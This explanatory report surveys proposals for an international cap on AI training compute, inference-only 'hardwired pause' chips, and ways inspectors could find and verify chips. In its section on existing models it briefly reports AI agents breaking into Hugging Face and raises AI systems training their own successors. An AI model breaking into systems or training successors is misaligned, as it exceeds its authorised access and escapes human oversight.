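| 10,000 | 33 minutes | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days |
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 33 minutes | 5.6 hours |

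A cluster of 1,000 chips could finish a forbidden training run in less than a month, so the draft would require clusters of that size to be monitored. All of Colossus 2 could finish the same run in about 23 minutes. Occasional visits to a large site would therefore be useless, and the draft calls for continuous checks on how the chips are used.

The cap on post-training is easier to break. Sixteen H100s could reach the 10²³ FLOP limit in 145 days, or about 73 days with 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues call the route to 10²⁴ "somewhat impractical" for people with undeclared chips, which is fair for a new model, but someone modifying an existing model could exceed the post-training limit within a few months on a cluster that nobody had to declare. Memory would be an obstacle for the largest models, because 16 H100s have only 1,280 gigabytes in total, but many capable models are much smaller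 than Llama 3.1 405B.

Under the draft, chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by fast links or work together on a task. Three standard servers in one building, each with eight H100s, would exceed the limit. Training spread over many small sites could escape a definition based on computing speed, so MIRI proposes also limiting each cluster's total memory. Owners of larger clusters could keep their chips, but small clusters might have to move into a monitored data centre, where their owners would use them remotely.

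### How better algorithms erode the limits

Better algorithms make a fixed compute limit looser every year. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. To hold capability constant, the limit would have to fall at the same rate:

equivalent limit after *t* years = 10²⁴ ÷ 3ᵗ

After five years the divisor is 243, so the limit would have to be about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than half the level at which monitoring begins under the draft. Sixteen H100s could perform that much computation in about six days.

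The limit on clusters would have to shrink too. A limit of 16 H100-equivalents would fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. An H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer hardware, according to MIRI, so the limit would begin to cover ordinary home computers in the fourth or fifth year. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

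The threefold estimate comes from research by Ho and colleagues on models from 2012 to 2023. Newer estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two to six times a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the annual fall at several-fold, and possibly tenfold or more. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes gains from post-training, gives 16 to 60 times a year.

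| Annual fall in compute needed | Equivalent limit after one year | Equivalent limit after five years | Time until 10²² FLOP can do what 10²⁴ did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5 × 10²³ | 3 × 10²² | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | 3 × 10²³ | 4 × 10²¹ | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 2 × 10²³ | 1 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 years |
| 10-fold | 1 × 10²³ | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 2 years |
| 16-fold | 6 × 10²² | 1 × 10¹⁸ | 20 months |
| 60-fold | 2 × 10²² | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 months |

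The last row cannot be right over five years, because it implies that one H100 could train, in a second or two, a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP. A rate measured over two unusually productive years is a poor guide to the next five, but it may be a fair guide to the next one or two, and MIRI imagined that the agreement would take effect one to two years after publication. After two years at the threefold rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start, about twice the compute used to train gpt-oss-120B. At the 16-fold rate, it would match a run of about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the largest runs of 2025, so the safety margin could be almost gone before the agreement took effect.

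Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions behind these estimates could change the results by close to a factor of ten. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models with similar training compute and found yearly capability gains ranging from 0.1 to 1.6 units on its scale. Some recent gains may also be illusory, because developers may have tuned newer models to the tests or trained them on the questions.

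MIRI's higher figures measure catch-up, meaning how few resources later developers need to match what a leading model has already done. Followers can copy a leader's methods and train on its output. Epoch AI adds that most of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data. Under the draft, existing large models would stay in service and could keep producing such data. New models might then approach the old frontier quickly without going beyond it. MIRI does not think the frontier of 2025 was dangerous enough to threaten humanity, so on its view this would be tolerable, but it would use up the margin the low cap is meant to provide.

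Some evidence suggests that a cap on compute would itself slow the algorithmic progress that erodes it. Researchers usually measure efficiency gains over time, but developers' compute budgets have also grown about fourfold a year, so it is hard to tell how much of the gains depends on larger budgets. Experiments and earlier estimates in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that much of the measured gain comes from a few innovations that save far more compute in large runs than in small ones, chiefly the switch to the transformer, the design behind modern language models. If so, developers confined to 10²⁴ FLOP would gain less from new algorithms than past trends imply. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review that also supports this idea, finding that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and test. But the review's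 own experiments were small, and nobody has observed how algorithms develop under a worldwide cap.

MIRI does not rely on this effect. The draft would restrict research into better algorithms, and the Technical Body would test models trained within the limits to see whether they were becoming too capable. These tests would cover only declared models, so they would miss a secret project that used better methods.

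### The dispute over the 16-chip limit

A critic of the draft argued in an online discussion that a limit of 16 chips is needlessly low. The largest training runs at the time used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and 16 H100s at 50% utilization would take almost 2,000 years to match one. Even if algorithms became ten times more efficient, 64 H100s would take about 50 years. Since the largest runs had not caused a catastrophe, the critic saw no reason to forbid clusters that could barely approach them.

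In reply, the draft's authors referred the critic to their reasons for the 10²⁴ threshold. They judge the danger by that figure, which is one five-hundredth of the critic's, so the same 16 chips would need two to four years instead of 2,000. They also pointed out that 8-bit training would halve the critic's times. MIRI adds that a two-year run would be longer than any before it and that someone might detect it.

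The two sides agree on the arithmetic but disagree about how much algorithms will improve. The critic allowed for a single tenfold gain, which would take about two years if algorithms improved threefold a year. After five years at that rate, matching a 2025 frontier training run would take about eight years on 16 chips and two years on 64. If algorithms instead improved tenfold a year over the same period, 16 chips would need about a week. A limit of 64 chips would therefore be safe if the ban on research worked well, but if the ban failed, even a limit of 16 would not be safe for long.

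Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and are roughly what a well-funded university laboratory has in its cluster, so a limit of 64 would spare more researchers from moving their chips. It would do little to help enforcement, though, because Scher and colleagues expect any cluster below about 100 chips to be difficult to find. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters of 16. The draft still allows the limit to be reduced to eight, which would widen the safety margin in theory but make violations even harder to find.

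### Reinforcement learning and inference

Developers now get a growing share of their improvements from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, software or another model grades the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The draft counts this as training, and its cap on post-training could be a serious restriction. DeepSeek reported using about 147,000 hours of chip time to turn its V3 base model into R1, one of the best-known models that reason at length before answering. The chips were H800s, which calculate about as fast as H100s, so at 20% to 60% of peak speed the training used between 1 and 3 × 10²³ FLOP. This would have narrowly exceeded the cap, so the draft would have blocked it. A developer with a more efficient method could produce a similar improvement within the cap.

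The operations are also harder to count. Suppose a model writes ten answers of equal length to a problem and then trains on the best one. Writing each token takes two operations per active parameter, so writing all ten answers takes 20 operations per active parameter for each token of the chosen answer. Training on that answer takes six more. The total is 26 if inspectors count the writing and six if they do not. Scher and colleagues do not specify which count applies, or whether several post-training runs on the same model add up towards the cap. MIRI acknowledges that the rules for counting FLOP need more work.

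Counting everything the model generates would stop developers from understating their training. But models also generate answers for customers, and a developer could later train on the best of those. Inspectors would then have to trace where the training data came from as well as measure what the chips were doing.

The draft sets no limit on the compute used for inference, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that heavier use of inference can make a finished model more capable. A developer could therefore train a model just below 10²⁴ FLOP, or take an older model trained far above that cap, and run it on a huge monitored cluster. Scher and colleagues recognise that a new way to make much better use of inference would be a major risk to their agreement, because it could arrive with little warning.

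The most serious risk is that existing models could do AI research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that such models could substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence through inference alone. More than a year later, AI companies report that their models are making internal research faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models what happens when AI systems do a growing share of AI research while the supply of chips and human researchers stays fixed. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations. The largest source of uncertainty was again how fast efficiency improves.

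Tadepalli's result shows why holding hardware constant might not be enough to stop progress, but it does not give the odds of a runaway under the draft agreement. The model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, which a cap would create deliberately, and assumes that AI research is legal. Scher and colleagues say that if existing models could do AI research, governments would have to control inference as well as training. They expect inference controls to be more invasive, so they want the limits in place before such models exist. Any model finished before the agreement takes effect could stay in use, so each delay would raise the level of capability that remains legal.

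## Ending production of chips that can train new models

The draft by Scher and colleagues would leave chips able to train new models and rely on inspectors to monitor how owners use them. In October 2026, a working paper by more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed changing the chips instead. Under its "hardwired pause", factories would switch to inference-only chips, which run finished models efficiently but are impractical for training new ones. The statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, who co-wrote the paper, explained the plan in a Nautilus interview, *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

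Chipmakers would first switch from producing training-capable chips, such as those Nvidia sells to large data centres, to producing inference-only chips. As the new chips became available, governments would retire the old ones so that nobody could use them to restart the race. Some old chips could remain in "scientific preserves" under international control, where researchers would run declared projects in the open, as Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen wrote in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. The preserves would have to be small, because a government that seized one with 100,000 modern chips could train a frontier model within months.

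The authors assume that the United States and China both want to pause but do not trust each other. Krueger, another of the authors, argues in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026) that inference-only chips would reduce the need for trust, because nobody could use them to advance the frontier even after stealing or smuggling them. They would also slow breakout. A government that expelled inspectors under the draft treaty could start training at once on the chips it already had, but under a completed hardwired pause it would first have to make new chips that could train models.

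### What training needs that inference does not

In each layer of a model, a chip multiplies a list of incoming numbers, *x*, by a grid of weights, *W*. Inference stops there, but training also uses an error signal, *g*, which shows how the layer's output should change:

forward step: *y* = *Wx*

passing the error back: *Wᵀg*

finding the change to the weights: *gxᵀ*

updating the weights: new *W* = *W* − (step size × *gxᵀ*)

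The superscript T means that rows and columns are swapped. The chip must also store *x* for each layer until the error signal reaches that layer, and it needs memory for the new weights. Training also requires very fast links between chips, because none can begin the next step until all of them have shared their results, as Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains.

Chip designers cannot prevent training by leaving out the backward steps, because these use the same general kind of multiplication as the forward step. Programmers can often train models on chips sold for inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of Amazon's Inferentia. In *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs* (2026), researchers extended inference software so that a phone's AI processor could do part of the backward calculation. They trained only a small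 add-on to an existing model, and the phone's ordinary processor stored and updated the new weights. This is very far from frontier training, but it shows that regulators could not assume a chip sold for inference is unable to train models.

A true inference-only chip would therefore have to be less flexible. Its designers could fix the order of operations, make its links to other chips too slow for large-scale training, or remove much of its arithmetic capacity. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) reports that generating text uses less than 10% of a typical chip's arithmetic capacity but needs a great deal of memory. A chip with a tenth of the arithmetic capacity could generate text at nearly the same speed but would train models about ten times more slowly. A cheater might compensate by using ten times as many chips, so slow links between chips would matter too.

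But such a chip would process long prompts slowly, because models read the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. Chipmakers have begun to split the work between two kinds of chip. AI Central's *Tools For The Job* describes an Nvidia system in which ordinary training-capable chips read the prompt and specialised chips generate the answer. Switching to the inference systems now on sale would therefore leave many training-capable chips in data centres.

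### Tying a chip to approved models

The most secure design builds a single model into the chip. Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, has done this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. AI Central's *Hardwired* reports that the factory permanently etches the model's weights into the silicon, so no software can replace them. Taalas claims the chip generates about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, 74 times as many as an Nvidia H200, but nobody has published an independent test. Llama 3.1 405B, a larger model, would need about 50 chips at the same density.

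Even the Taalas chip is not completely fixed. It has rewritable memory for adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. Someone could train an adapter on an old chip and load it onto a Taalas chip, so regulators would have to approve adapters as well as models. If they banned adapters, developers would have fewer ways to correct a dangerous fault discovered after manufacture, and might have to replace the hardware. The chip also needs some general-purpose circuits. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) explains that language models multiply many numbers that change with each prompt, and permanent weights do not remove that work. These circuits would probably be poor at training, but engineers would need to test this before governments relied on it.

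A more flexible chip could use cryptographic licences. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which a circuit on the chip generates a random number, and a regulator uses a secret key to sign a licence for that number. The circuit checks the signature against a public key that the factory built into it. The number is new each time, so old licences cannot be reused. The paper's example assumes about 1,000 such circuits on each chip, each needing two licences a day.

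This kind of licence controls whether a chip works, but not which model it runs. To control that, the chip would also have to check a signature on the model's weights and prevent anyone from changing them afterwards. Governments would then have to decide who held the signing key. If the United States and China both had to sign every licence, either could shut down the other's data centres by refusing to sign. Chips with built-in models avoid this problem because they need no licence.

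### Controlling the factories

*AI breakout time* argues that governments could enforce the change because so few companies can make advanced chips. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon. Each one ships in containers that fill 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and ASML buys the mirrors from a single German company, Zeiss. The paper argues that governments could control the whole supply chain through ASML, partly because a $400 million sale is much easier to trace than a $40,000 one. A TechCentral.ie column, *The great threat from artificial intelligence*, objects that ASML has competitors that could overtake it. But a competitor would need its own advanced lasers and optics, and governments could monitor the suppliers of those too.

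TSMC's factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced AI chips. Daily AI News' *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* treats TSMC as the only company that can make the most advanced chips, which is an exaggeration, since Samsung and Intel also have EUV machines. A country without these machines would find it very hard to build a new factory for advanced chips. But the factories that already have them could make chips that can train new models as well as chips that can't, so inspectors would have to work inside the factories and check each design. Daily AI News accepts that chip production would need strict monitoring.

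Restricting high-bandwidth memory could be a more selective control, because only a few companies make it and the leading training chips depend on it. The Taalas chip, which has a model built in, uses none. But more flexible inference-only chips would need plenty of memory, so governments could severely restrict the supply only if they chose chips with built-in models.

Officials would also have to track training-capable chips made before the halt or for the preserves. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends tracking production closely enough to ensure that only monitored data centres receive new chips. Inspectors could begin by counting wafers, the silicon discs on which factories print chips. A standard wafer fits about 60 H100-sized chips, so 100,000 chips would take at least 1,600 wafers. One of TSMC's largest factories can process that many in a day. An annual count that was wrong by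 0.2% could therefore miss enough chips for a frontier training cluster.

Inspectors would do better to follow individual chips. They could record each chip's serial number at the factory, then check it when another plant adds the memory, when the finished server ships, and at the data centre. Missing numbers would show roughly where chips had disappeared. Fithian adds that companies leave long paper trails when they buy such expensive equipment, partly to claim tax deductions. Inference-only chips would need less tracking if nobody found a practical way to train on them.

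### The years of changeover

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2025 that inference-only chips would take one to four years to develop. If governments stopped production of current chips immediately, data centres would get no new AI chips until the inference-only ones were ready, but waiting would let the stock of training-capable chips keep growing.

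After that, factories could replace all the old chips in about 20 months if they matched the last year's output. Epoch AI reports that sales are growing 2.5-fold a year, which means that about 60% of the world's AI computing power is less than a year old. The whole changeover would then take about three to six years, and a ten-year pause would still depend on checks on old chips during that time. Fithian says the tools for those checks are still in development.

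In an online discussion, *Is a pause enforceable*, a reader objected that monitoring is harder when inference remains legal, because a busy data centre is no longer suspicious. The reply was that cheating would require an enormous deception. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model, on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. A government that wanted to train a much more capable model would have to pretend for months or years that an even larger cluster was serving customers.

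Krueger says that governments could locate and govern more than 99.9% of existing chips. Epoch AI's estimates for China imply that the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the missing 0.1% would amount to about 20,000. Even if those chips were as fast as the ones that trained Astra and all worked together, they would need about two years to repeat the run. But they could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP cap in the draft by Scher and colleagues in less than two days. The hardwired pause can tolerate more missing chips because it is meant to prevent models well beyond Astra, whereas Scher and colleagues want to stay far below the current frontier.

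### How long the pause could last

Holliday suggests a pause of "maybe 10 years". With Eichengreen and Fithian, he wrote in Mint that it could last a decade or more, depending on factors such as how quickly training becomes more efficient. The table shows why training efficiency matters so much. It starts with a secret project with ten times Astra's compute, which would need about a million of the same chips for four to six months.

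| Annual gain in training efficiency | Chips needed after 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25-fold | 512,000 | 328,000 | 107,000 |
| 1.5-fold | 296,000 | 132,000 | 17,000 |
| 2-fold | 125,000 | 31,000 | 980 |
| 3-fold | 37,000 | 4,100 | 17 |

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use 10,000 H100-equivalents as a size that outsiders can detect, though they warn that this figure comes from a single analysis. If efficiency triples each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the secret project would need fewer than 10,000 chips after a little over four years. The chips that trained Astra are faster than H100s, which would extend this by up to about a year. The project would stay above that size for a decade only if efficiency improved by no more than about 60% a year, and the lowest recent estimate is that it doubles each year.

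A decade is therefore plausible only if a shortage of chips for experiments slows research into better algorithms, or if inspectors can find much smaller sites. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday concede that cheating could become easier to hide as algorithms improve. They also argue that a government tempted to cheat would weigh the immediate gain against what it would lose if the agreement collapsed.

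The hardwired pause does remove another threat to a long agreement, because new chips that could not train models would not add to the stock of training-capable chips. In most plans that stock keeps growing, so a government that decides to cheat needs less time each year to catch up with the frozen frontier. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models this problem and finds that cooperation remains in both countries' interests for only about 32 months when the cost of monitoring is half the baseline, and that they have no reason to cooperate at all when it is double the baseline. The stock would start growing again if engineers learned to convert the new chips, which would already be in data centres around the world.

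### China's own chips

ASML's monopoly gives governments less control over China, which already makes AI chips with older lithography machines. Fithian replies that China has come closer than any other country to a complete domestic supply chain but still needs foreign components. He also says China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 China had about 2 million H100-equivalents and OpenAI had the use of 1.7 million, which does not clearly support his claim. But China's chips are spread among many companies, so secretly assembling a cluster as large as the one that trained Astra would still be difficult.

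China's chip output matters more under this plan than its present size suggests. If Nvidia stopped making training-capable chips and Huawei did not, Huawei could become the world's main source of them. Inspectors would therefore need access to Chinese factories as well as TSMC's. Holliday says the research covered only a pause that both countries want. Fithian thinks other countries could slow a superpower that refused to join, but would find it much harder to stop one.

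Chinese developers learn from American models, so they might also progress more slowly if American companies paused. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow the American leaders. This gives the United States some time to negotiate, but much less than a decade.

China's objection would be that it could end up at a greater disadvantage than before the pause if the agreement failed. The most advanced chip factories are in Taiwan and in countries allied with the United States, and they could switch back to making training-capable chips.

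### The cost to chipmakers

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in September for developing AI "as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). The company would have much to lose, because its strengths in high-bandwidth memory and networking would be worth less if customers bought chips with built-in models. But it would not have to start from nothing, since it bought the inference business of Groq, a chip designer, for $20 billion in December 2025. Replacing the world's AI chips would also bring chipmakers many orders. Demand might fall afterwards, because customers would have less reason to upgrade while the models stayed the same.

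Chips with built-in models are a risky purchase today because a better model may appear within months. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday argue that a pause would make these chips more attractive by keeping the approved models current for longer. They acknowledge that a pause could also make the developers of those models very powerful, since no competitor could train a replacement, and they say regulation would have to prevent these companies from exploiting their position.

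### What existing models could still do

A hardwired pause would not make existing models safe. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were already trained, and inference-only chips might have run them just as well. As a partial answer, the authors propose restricting the chips to models that have passed safety tests. People could still run other models on old chips until governments retired them, and on home computers after that. *The Closing Window* argues that if existing models could cause a catastrophe, governments would have to monitor inference too, even on small clusters.

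Holliday says inference-only chips would also prevent AI systems from training their own successors. An approved model running on these chips could still help researchers find more efficient training methods. Anyone with a few thousand hidden training-capable chips could then use those methods, which would end the pause sooner.

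## Finding chips and checking what they are used for

A few thousand hidden chips could defeat either a cap on training runs or a hardwired pause. Verification, in which each party checks that the others keep an agreement, therefore requires inspectors to find existing chips and establish what the owners of known chips do with them. Ordinary records and satellite images already help a great deal in finding large clusters. Checking use is harder because the same chips can train models and run them, and the best evidence of what a chip is doing is often a commercial or military secret.

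### Declarations, sales records and location signals

Governments would bring most chips under an agreement by declaring their clusters. Inspectors would then visit to count the chips and install cameras so that none could be removed unnoticed. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, this work could begin immediately. A declaration reveals where a country keeps its chips and how many it has, which is sensitive for military and intelligence sites, but it cannot show that the country has declared all of them.

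Sales records can help investigators check whether all chips are accounted for. *How to Catch a GPU* uses Epoch AI's figures to show that investigators can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips produced to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million went to China and 3.4 million to a mixture of small companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these as well, which would leave around a million. The largest hidden cluster could therefore have roughly a million chips at most, and probably fewer, since no single buyer is likely to have them all. However, the records expose companies' purchases to a rival, and they identify who owns the chips but not which building they are in.

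Registration would make the records more useful. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes the rules in "Plan A", a proposed deal between the United States and China. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would register with their government and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. The post compares these rules with American rules on addictive medicines. The comparison is fair for the paperwork, but a government that wanted to cheat on the deal would be running its own register.

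New chips could also report their location. A server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. Servers in several places can narrow the area while revealing only the general region. The chip signs each reply with a secret key, so anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. Present chips may not protect their keys well enough to stop a state from extracting them.

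American politicians want location tracking for chips mainly to stop smuggling. The Chip Security Act would require it for exported advanced chips. A House committee approved the act in 2026 and senators put a companion version in their annual defence bill, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*. An American export rule would not cover chips made by Huawei.

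### Why small clusters are hard to find

A search for undeclared sites would begin with cooling equipment. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 MW of heat and needs cooling towers or large water chillers, but it fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres. That combination is unusual, since only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A cluster of 1,000 needs only the sort of chiller that hospitals and supermarkets have, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

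*How to Catch a GPU* describes a test in which software searching satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones. Satellites can fly over a country without permission, though they show only the outside of a building. Aircraft capture more detail, but a government can close its airspace to them.

Electricity records can help identify a data centre by its heavy load, which hardly changes between day and night. Inspectors would need help from the utility company. They would also need to rule out smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines, which have similar loads. Looking for smaller data centres would mean checking many more sites. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, and the number above 0.1 MW at 10,000 to 30,000.

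The table shows how much an undeclared cluster could compute before inspectors found it, if its chips ran at 50% of peak speed with 16-bit numbers.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Found after 30 days (FLOP) | Found after one year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 1.3 × 10²³ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |

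How quickly inspectors must find hidden chips depends on the legal limit on training compute. Scher and colleagues propose a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, which 1,000 hidden chips could exceed within a month, so inspectors would have to find them before anyone switched them on. Two of the proposals listed in *How to Catch a GPU* ban only training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take 10,000 chips more than six years. A higher cap makes the search much easier but allows far more capable models.

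These estimates assume that the owner has not tried to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but they cannot rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000. They rely on public research, and intelligence agencies may do better. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips through the supply chain instead of searching for buildings, partly because developers may learn to train one model across many small sites.

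### Informants and challenge inspections

People can reveal a site that looks ordinary in aerial or satellite images. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, describes six largely independent ways to verify compliance. Three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These need little new technology, so governments could use them sooner than the technical methods.

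It is uncertain how well whistleblowing would work. A large secret project needs builders, engineers and suppliers, any of whom might talk, but a small one could rely on a few loyal people. Whistleblowers might also expose secrets unrelated to the agreement, so Baker and colleagues favour private reports on a narrow range of subjects. Intelligence agencies can work without the other country's consent, but they often cannot share their evidence without revealing how they got it.

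A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a suspected site, which could turn a tip into evidence that others can check. Inspectors would look for chips, and finding none would clear only that building on that day. They need no new technology, only a right of entry. But they might enter a weapons laboratory unrelated to AI, so even an innocent government has reason to delay them. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed challenge inspections since 1997, but no member requested one in the first 25 years.

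### Inspectors inside AI companies

Inspectors based at a known site can watch the people as well as the machines. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would have broad physical access to each other's leading AI companies. They could read but not change internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use, most of which companies already keep. With this access, inspectors could enforce detailed rules, such as limits on post-training, that no one could check by outside measurement.

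The inspectors would also learn almost everything the company knew. AI Frontiers answers that much of this leaks already, because staff change jobs and talk, and because spies and hackers can steal the rest. This argument is reasonable for research ideas but weaker for customers' data and military work. An inspector inside a data centre could also learn how to sabotage it. If a government helped a company falsify its logs, inspectors who relied on those logs might miss the violation.

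*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspection as usable now, but it takes a lot of labour and leaves gaps between visits. The same paper cites a four-level scale of assurance for AI audits. At the top level, auditors would take hardware samples apart and monitor continuously for active deception, which the researchers who devised the scale do not consider feasible yet. Inspectors could therefore start work now, but they could not guarantee catching a state that had prepared carefully for their visits.

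### Slowing the links between chips

Inspectors could learn much less and still prevent large training runs if they limited the connections between chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a group of 128 chips with fast links between them and a very slow link to everything outside. The slow link can carry answers to users, which are short pieces of text, but the corrections that chips exchange during training are too large to send quickly. For a model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, one full set of corrections takes up 200 gigabytes. A link that carried one megabyte a second could deliver over 100,000 tokens a second, but would need more than two days to send the corrections once.

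To enforce a limit on the speed of links between groups of chips, inspectors would have to check the cabling and make sure nobody changed it, but they would not need to see any code. The equipment needs only small modifications. But the limit is less useful for enforcing a low cap on training compute, because a group of 128 H100s running at 50% of peak speed could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about six months without any outside connection. Developers are also finding ways to train with less communication, so inspectors might have to make the links slower over time.

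### Recording the work and running it again

A data centre could keep a record of every job and let inspectors repeat a sample. To check a training run, they would start from one saved version of the model, repeat the recorded steps, and see whether the result matches the next saved version. To check inference, they would rerun a recorded prompt and compare the new answer with the recorded one. They would do this on a separate cluster that both governments trusted not to leak the model or the data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls such a cluster "a tall order".

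Exact matches between repeated runs seemed unlikely, because chips round their results and the order of addition affects the rounding. A machine that keeps three digits gives 1,000 for (1,000 + 4) + 4, but 1,010 for 1,000 + (4 + 4). If inspectors had to accept small differences, an operator might use them to hide undeclared work. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that repeated runs agreed to the last bit when the chip type, software, model and division of work stayed the same, except with some programs for heavily compressed models. Operators would also have to log how many requests the chip was processing at once, which adds one number per step.

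Cankaya also wrote software that reproduced the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, so inspectors might not need identical hardware. The full test used a model with four billion parameters and covered only inference. Nobody has yet shown the same precision for a training run spread over thousands of chips.

Inspectors also need to know that the operator did not write the records afterwards. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would sit on every data line between a cluster and the outside world. It would calculate a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if the data change but does not reveal them. Inspectors would keep the hashes and could later demand the data behind any of them. Passive optical splitters would let each side check what the other receives, so neither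 would have to trust a processor the other supplied. The device would make it hard to get the results of a secret job out of the cluster, but it would not stop the job from running. It exists only as a design, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months.

Random checks catch false records at a predictable rate:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share of records that are false)^(number of checks)

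If 0.1% of records are false, inspectors who check 3,200 have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are. But 0.1% of what Colossus 2 could compute in 90 days is about 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than four times the cap in the draft by Scher and colleagues. If all records covered equal amounts of work, inspectors would need about 15,000 checks for the same chance of catching a run at the cap.

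Missing records are a different problem. Inspectors would have to add up the verified work and compare it with what the chips could have done:

unexplained chip-hours = number of chips × hours − chip-hours covered by verified records

At Colossus 2, a run at the draft's cap would take only about 0.02% of the chip-hours in those 90 days. Chips lose far more time than that to ordinary delays, so this accounting could not rule out a run just above 10²⁴ FLOP, though it could rule out a secret frontier run at a giant site. To rule out the smaller run, inspectors would need to know almost continuously what each chip was doing.

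### Sensors on the power supply

Training and inference draw electricity in different patterns, which a sensor outside the chip can detect without reading any code. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of work. A statistical model learned the patterns of permitted inference and idleness, without any examples of training, and flagged anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

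Two earlier tests in 2026 took the opposite approach, teaching software to recognise training. The software reached 97% and 98% accuracy on ordinary cases, but it detected less than half of the training hidden by some unfamiliar disguises. Kimpson's method avoids that weakness but depends on a trustworthy recording of permitted work. When that recording was corrupt, the monitor could miss hidden training without any sign of failure. Inspectors can sometimes expose the fault by running a known training job as a test.

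The experiment used one chip and a model of 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the models commercial services run. If the same rate of false alarms held at a site with 100,000 chips, inspectors would receive about 11,000 an hour. They would have to combine signals from many chips before investigating any of them, and nobody has published a test of that at scale.

### Tamper-resistant hardware and mathematical proof

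Another approach is to attach a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared job, and control which other chips the chip could contact. A sealed enclosure would destroy the chip if anyone tried to tamper with it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

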